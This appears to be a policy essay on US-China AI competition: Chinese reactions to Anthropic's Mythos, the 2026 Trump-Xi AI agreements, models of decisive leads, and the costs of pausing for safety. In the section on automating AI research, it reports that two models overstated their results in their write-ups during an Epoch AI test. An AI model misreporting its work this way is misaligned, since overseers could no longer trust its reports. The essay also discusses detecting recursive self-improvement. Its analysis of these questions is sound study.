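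Chinese technology writers mostly believed Anthropic, although its chief executive is one of the Chinese government's harshest critics in the industry and some Chinese users call its model "anti-China AI". ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated several of their articles and found slightly grudging respect. Beria, by contrast, suspected a trap when his own spies told him about the atomic bomb.

The Chinese writers worried about being left out. Founder Park, an outlet for people who run start-ups, pointed out that followers cannot copy a model that its maker does not sell, and will struggle even to learn how it works. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were more immediately concerned about security. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as everyone else. Members of Glasswing would learn about its flaws and repair them, while Chinese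 companies would have to find the flaws themselves and would stay exposed for longer. IDC expected the gap in security technology to widen.

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had also come to fear that the United States would use Mythos as a cyber weapon, and resented China's lack of access to it, even for ordinary purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* describes the report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The officials were drafting possible responses, such as sanctions or putting American AI companies on a restricted list, in case the United States acted first. Such penalties would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China.

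Mythos also made the Chinese government reconsider its approach to Chinese models. In June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Ten days later Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Yet Moonshot released Kimi K3 worldwide that week, apparently without close official scrutiny.

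ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* gives conflicting forecasts of what would happen when a Chinese company caught up with Mythos. One writer put the chance of a restricted release, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first, at 65 percent. Another thought an ordinary public release just as likely as a restricted one. A third expected the state to keep the model secret, as it had kept its nuclear weapons programme secret under Mao.

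This is the clearest case so far of Chinese officials recognising an American lead in one specific ability, and it took them at most five months. They were frightened by a tool for breaking into computers, which they could take seriously without believing in AGI. Both governments now worry about the same thing for the same reason.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and each time they got a little further on AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese government's announcement that the two countries would hold official talks on AI. The American government had made no such announcement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. Bessent, who later led the American side of the talks, had written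 that spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

Each side suspected the other's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Trump wanted AI talks because he was afraid of losing. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just made with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, and by that measure China was gaining the upper hand. In Washington, the head of a Meta-funded advocacy group had accused China of running a propaganda campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centres.

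At the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups might stop disputes from getting worse.

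The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, and that American companies still had to stay ahead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

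The White House also said in September that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The name covers all AI, from customer service chatbots to Mythos. If Chinese officials start to use it, American analysts who count those officials' mentions of superintelligence will find it even harder to tell whether China is trying to build one.

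## Whether an AI race could be decided before rivals respond

Britain took the lead in artillery about 80 years before it used that lead in a war against the Qing. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb. Some people who expect very powerful AI soon think the next follower will have only months. They argue that AI will speed up research on weapons, factories and AI itself, so that a small lead becomes a huge one while the other side is still working out what has happened. If they are right, states would learn of an AI race by losing it, because *D* in the timing condition would be shorter than any government's *L* + *R*.

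### A century of weapons in a decade

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known military version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If one year of AI-driven research is worth ten ordinary years, a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would have a lead of the same size.

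By the same arithmetic, a seven-month lead would be worth about six ordinary years, far less than the coalition had. Aschenbrenner argues separately that even a lead this short could be decisive. He thinks that if AI improves itself very quickly, a few months could separate systems about as capable as people from far more capable ones, and the better systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. This depends on how sudden the first jump in capability is, and the Gulf War provides no evidence about that.

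Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disable even a nuclear arsenal by finding a rival's submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and shooting down any that remained. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), gives an example of how this might begin. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, navies would face sensors in 2040 that they would otherwise have expected in about 2130. The United States is building submarines that it plans to use for decades, but they deter attacks only while they are hard to find.

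The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The attacker also has the harder task, because it must find every submarine and may lose several cities if it misses one.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's version needs no war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth itself speeds up. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

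*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is the same for every country. A larger economy grows faster, so it pulls away. Output eventually becomes infinite, which in practice means that the economy hits some limit that the formula leaves out.

The formula also shows why a follower might notice too late. Suppose the leader starts 20 percent larger than its rival and growing by 10 percent a year. After five years it is 40 percent larger, a gap that would worry the rival but hardly look decisive. The leader is twice as large after eight years, three times as large after nine, and 21 times as large five weeks before the end of the tenth.

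Trade weakens this argument, as Davidson recognises. Countries that trade with each other grow roughly as one economy, so a leader with a quarter of world output would lose to the rest of the world combined, and would need more than half to win. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share from about 25 percent to about 70 percent. This arithmetic works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, since a 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold. The ratio would go from one-third to eight-thirds, which gives a share of 73 percent.

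But Britain was a small country, and even at its peak it produced only about a tenth of the world's output. This is good evidence that a new technology can multiply a country's share of world output, but not that one country can produce more than half of it.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI would also be most valuable where the factories and workers are, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, who would then build the new robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only if its government made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop such sales. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies,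 which already produce more than half of world output, to extend their export controls on chips.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers raised the similar question of whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence, but did not answer it. Historians use the term for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the others, including China. The Council accepted that AI able to do every human task would lead to explosive growth, but it set AGI aside, so its paper does not test Davidson's scenario.

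Estimates of how much AI would raise GDP range from 1 percent to more than 45 percent. The top figure is a yearly growth rate in a world where machines do all the work, so it isn't comparable with the others, which are one-off increases, mostly over about ten years. Goldman Sachs's estimate of a 7 percent increase would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, which could give a rival a long time to respond.

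The economists ranked the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though the Chinese government was expected to spend about $56 billion in 2025. The gap between countries' models was much smaller. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. In April the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeated the question about a second divergence and again left it open.

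### RAND's model of a decisive lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, tried to work out when a temporary lead in AGI would become permanent. His model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. He assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that people can deploy it reliably. In simplified form, the first two gaps change as follows:

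change in quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × use gap

change in use gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × use gap.

If *a* is negative, copying gradually closes the quality gap. If it is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve even faster, as in recursive self-improvement. The number *b* measures how much a country learns from using AI, and *c* measures how much improvements in AI encourage wider use.

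A lead can grow even if *a* and *d* are both negative, provided *bc* is greater than *ad*. If each gap would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own, *ad* is 0.04, so the lead grows if *b* and *c* are both 0.3, which makes *bc* 0.09. A country could therefore pull away permanently without an intelligence explosion if using its AI improved it quickly and the country quickly put better AI to use.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different numbers. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

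These shares are weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. He drew it at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in roughly five runs out of eight. It was positive in 96 percent of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. He warns that his results are not forecasts, and notes that fewer runs would diverge if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, which often happens because they have more to copy.

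Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and the follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs at every length. But where investment responded quickly, a head start of 24 months instead of 3 raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 percent. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether the follower loses, and a longer head start mainly makes the loss worse.

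He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength package of measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it. Acting earlier generally worked better. But the follower may not be able to take such measures. The United States, which leads the real contest, controls much of the supply of advanced chips. China can restrict some minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium, but this gives it much less leverage.

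### What seven months is worth

The average Chinese lag of seven months can mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI has estimated that the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, up from about 8 points a year before then. At 15 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 9 points. The rate may be a little lower, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about eight points and more than eight months apart, which implies at most 12 points a year. If progress became three times as fast, at 45 points a year, a seven-month lag would be a gap of about 26 points, more than three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

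Suppose an American company automates much of its research and triples its speed overnight, while the best Chinese company is seven months behind and continues at its old speed. For the next seven months, the Chinese company reaches levels that the American one passed before the change, so an outside tester who compares release dates keeps reporting a seven-month lag. Meanwhile, the gap grows from 9 points to 26. If the Chinese company still has not sped up after a year, the gap is about 39 points, more than four times the original, but the lag has risen only to about ten months.

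A Chinese official who watched only the lag would have little reason for alarm until late in the year. If the American company did not release its best models, the official might not see the change in either number. This is the best argument that the loser of an AI race could realise too late that it was losing, even though anyone can test the models on sale.

The example assumes the follower cannot speed up. If it makes the same breakthrough seven months later, the gap settles at 26 points and the follower still reaches every level seven months after the leader. The leader would then have to do something decisive within those seven months.

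### Reasons to expect a slower decision

Chinese companies have kept up with one acceleration already. By Epoch AI's estimate, AI progress almost doubled in speed in 2024, and Chinese models still stayed 4 to 14 months behind the best American ones. But both sides were then relying on human researchers and similar methods, so this may not be a good guide to what would happen if one side automated its research first.

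Ideas also leak to rivals. Davidson points out that a graph in OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, made such models much easier to copy. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also helps rivals copy them.

Leaks may speed up the race as well as narrow the gap between rivals. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes each developer by the number of further improvements that one improvement leads to, and adds links for improvements that spread to other developers. Progress sustains itself if the number for the whole network is above one. For example, if each improvement at either of two identical companies leads to 0.8 more at home and 0.3 more at the rival, neither company could sustain the process alone, but the two together could, because the total is 1.1. One developer could pull ahead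 in the paper's scenario of closed laboratories, where the gains are concentrated inside individual companies. All the paper's strategic numbers are illustrative.

Even a country with much better AI would need time to use it. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man at a banquet with his jaw wired shut. Ding's argument about diffusion makes the same point. Even if AI could run a factory by itself, the country would still have to build the ships and drones.

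A rival that expects to lose for good may also attack before the race is decided. It could wreck the leader's data centres instead of matching its AI, and a cyberattack or a missile strike takes much less time to prepare than a chip industry takes to build. The rival could therefore respond quickly even if it is years behind in computing. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may believe it would win. A belief that the race is about to be decided could then cause a war, whether or not the belief is correct.

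Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what the winner would do next. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year before China, and China starts a crash programme as soon as it finds out. The United States could hack or bomb the Chinese programme, share the technology, or grow rapidly for a year before China catches up. Gwern thinks people who call for a race should say which of these they expect the government to choose. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years after 1945, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building one.

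Davidson has a partial answer, since in his account the leader's plan is growth itself. But the leader would have to bar its own companies for years from selling their most valuable product abroad. A seven-month lead would be decisive only if AI made those months far more valuable than they are now, or if a government were willing to use them to attack.

### How much AI research AI can do

Much therefore depends on whether AI can automate AI research. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method,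 did better but still did not fully solve the task.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In November Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They have done much better in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof at once. An experiment in training a model costs money, takes time and often gives an ambiguous result, so the choice of experiment matters more.

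These results count against the view that AI was already doing AI research without humans in the autumn of 2026, but not against a large speed-up. A human team that uses AI to write its code and run its experiments can work faster even if the AI has no good ideas. AI companies also have better access to the evidence than outsiders do. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* drew attention to Anthropic's June report on its own progress towards recursive self-improvement. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer, and gave this as a reason to slow down. A company selling AI has some interest in making it sound powerful, though calling for a slowdown would be an unusual way to promote it.

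### What a pause would cost

The size of the American lead matters to Amodei's proposal because slowing down would use up some of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reported that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

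If rivals did not slow down, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up about 30 to 40 percent of a seven-month lead. If the lead was only five weeks, as it was for Kimi K3 on one broad index, even a 60-day wait would use up all of it. The same law could therefore look like a minor delay or a reckless one, depending on which estimate of the lead one believes.

The true cost should be lower, because researchers could go on working with the older model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by

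*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

A 90-day wait sets the leader back 30 days if the new model makes research 50 percent faster, and 60 days if it makes research three times as fast. The leader therefore loses the most time when AI is speeding up research the most, which is also when extra time for safety checks is most valuable. The loss recurs with each new model, and six losses of 30 days would use up most of a seven-month lead unless the leader could rebuild it.

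The United States may be able to slow down without losing its lead, because it has more chips. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in computing capacity and mainly had to avoid squandering it. Chinese developers who depend on copying American models would also slow down if those models came out later. Neither effect is certain, and a Chinese company with a good idea of its own would not have to wait for American models.

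Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to be able to give up part of its lead for safety, which he calls "cashing in". His example is a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but almost all of a seven-month one. He concludes that the United States must first get further ahead. Someone who accepts his arithmetic could equally conclude that it needs an agreement with China, since the lead would not shrink if both sides delayed. Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty fanciful because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

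Some safety rules would be a smaller handicap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with an American computing advantage of about ten to one.

Anthropic's first voluntary steps fall short of what it wants the law to require. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, a period that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead. It has also delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations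 of Claude to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days, which is not much time to learn how to control such a system.

### Signs that a decision point is near

A change in the speed of progress would be the easiest sign to see. Testers could publish the gap in points next to the lag in months. If the best score began to rise by 45 points a year instead of 15, and kept doing so over several releases, a stable lag would no longer be reassuring. One exceptional model would not be enough evidence of a change, since scores have always risen in jumps.

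*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that helps with research from a process in which each round of improvements increases the capacity for the next. The share of code that AI writes is evidence only that AI helps with research. To detect the process, Epoch AI or a government institute could repeat the October test every few months with new methods that the models had not seen. If the models went from 15 percent of the human gain to 100 percent on a fixed budget, and each generation then found better methods than the last, the process would be under way. Inside a company, the time between generations would shrink even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

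Outsiders might miss this if the company stopped releasing its best models and used them only for its own research. Evaluators working inside the company could see it, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. A foreign government would have to rely on what those evaluators published, on spies, or on noticing that data centres were using far more power than the company's customers could account for.

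Sytsma recommends watching how fast a country puts AI to use, how much of its income it invests in hardware and how much its models improve through use. If all three rise together in the leading country but stay flat in its rival, the lead is probably reinforcing itself. Economic growth would be a much later sign. In the example based on Davidson's formula, the leader was only 40 percent larger than its rival after five years, when half the time to respond had already passed.
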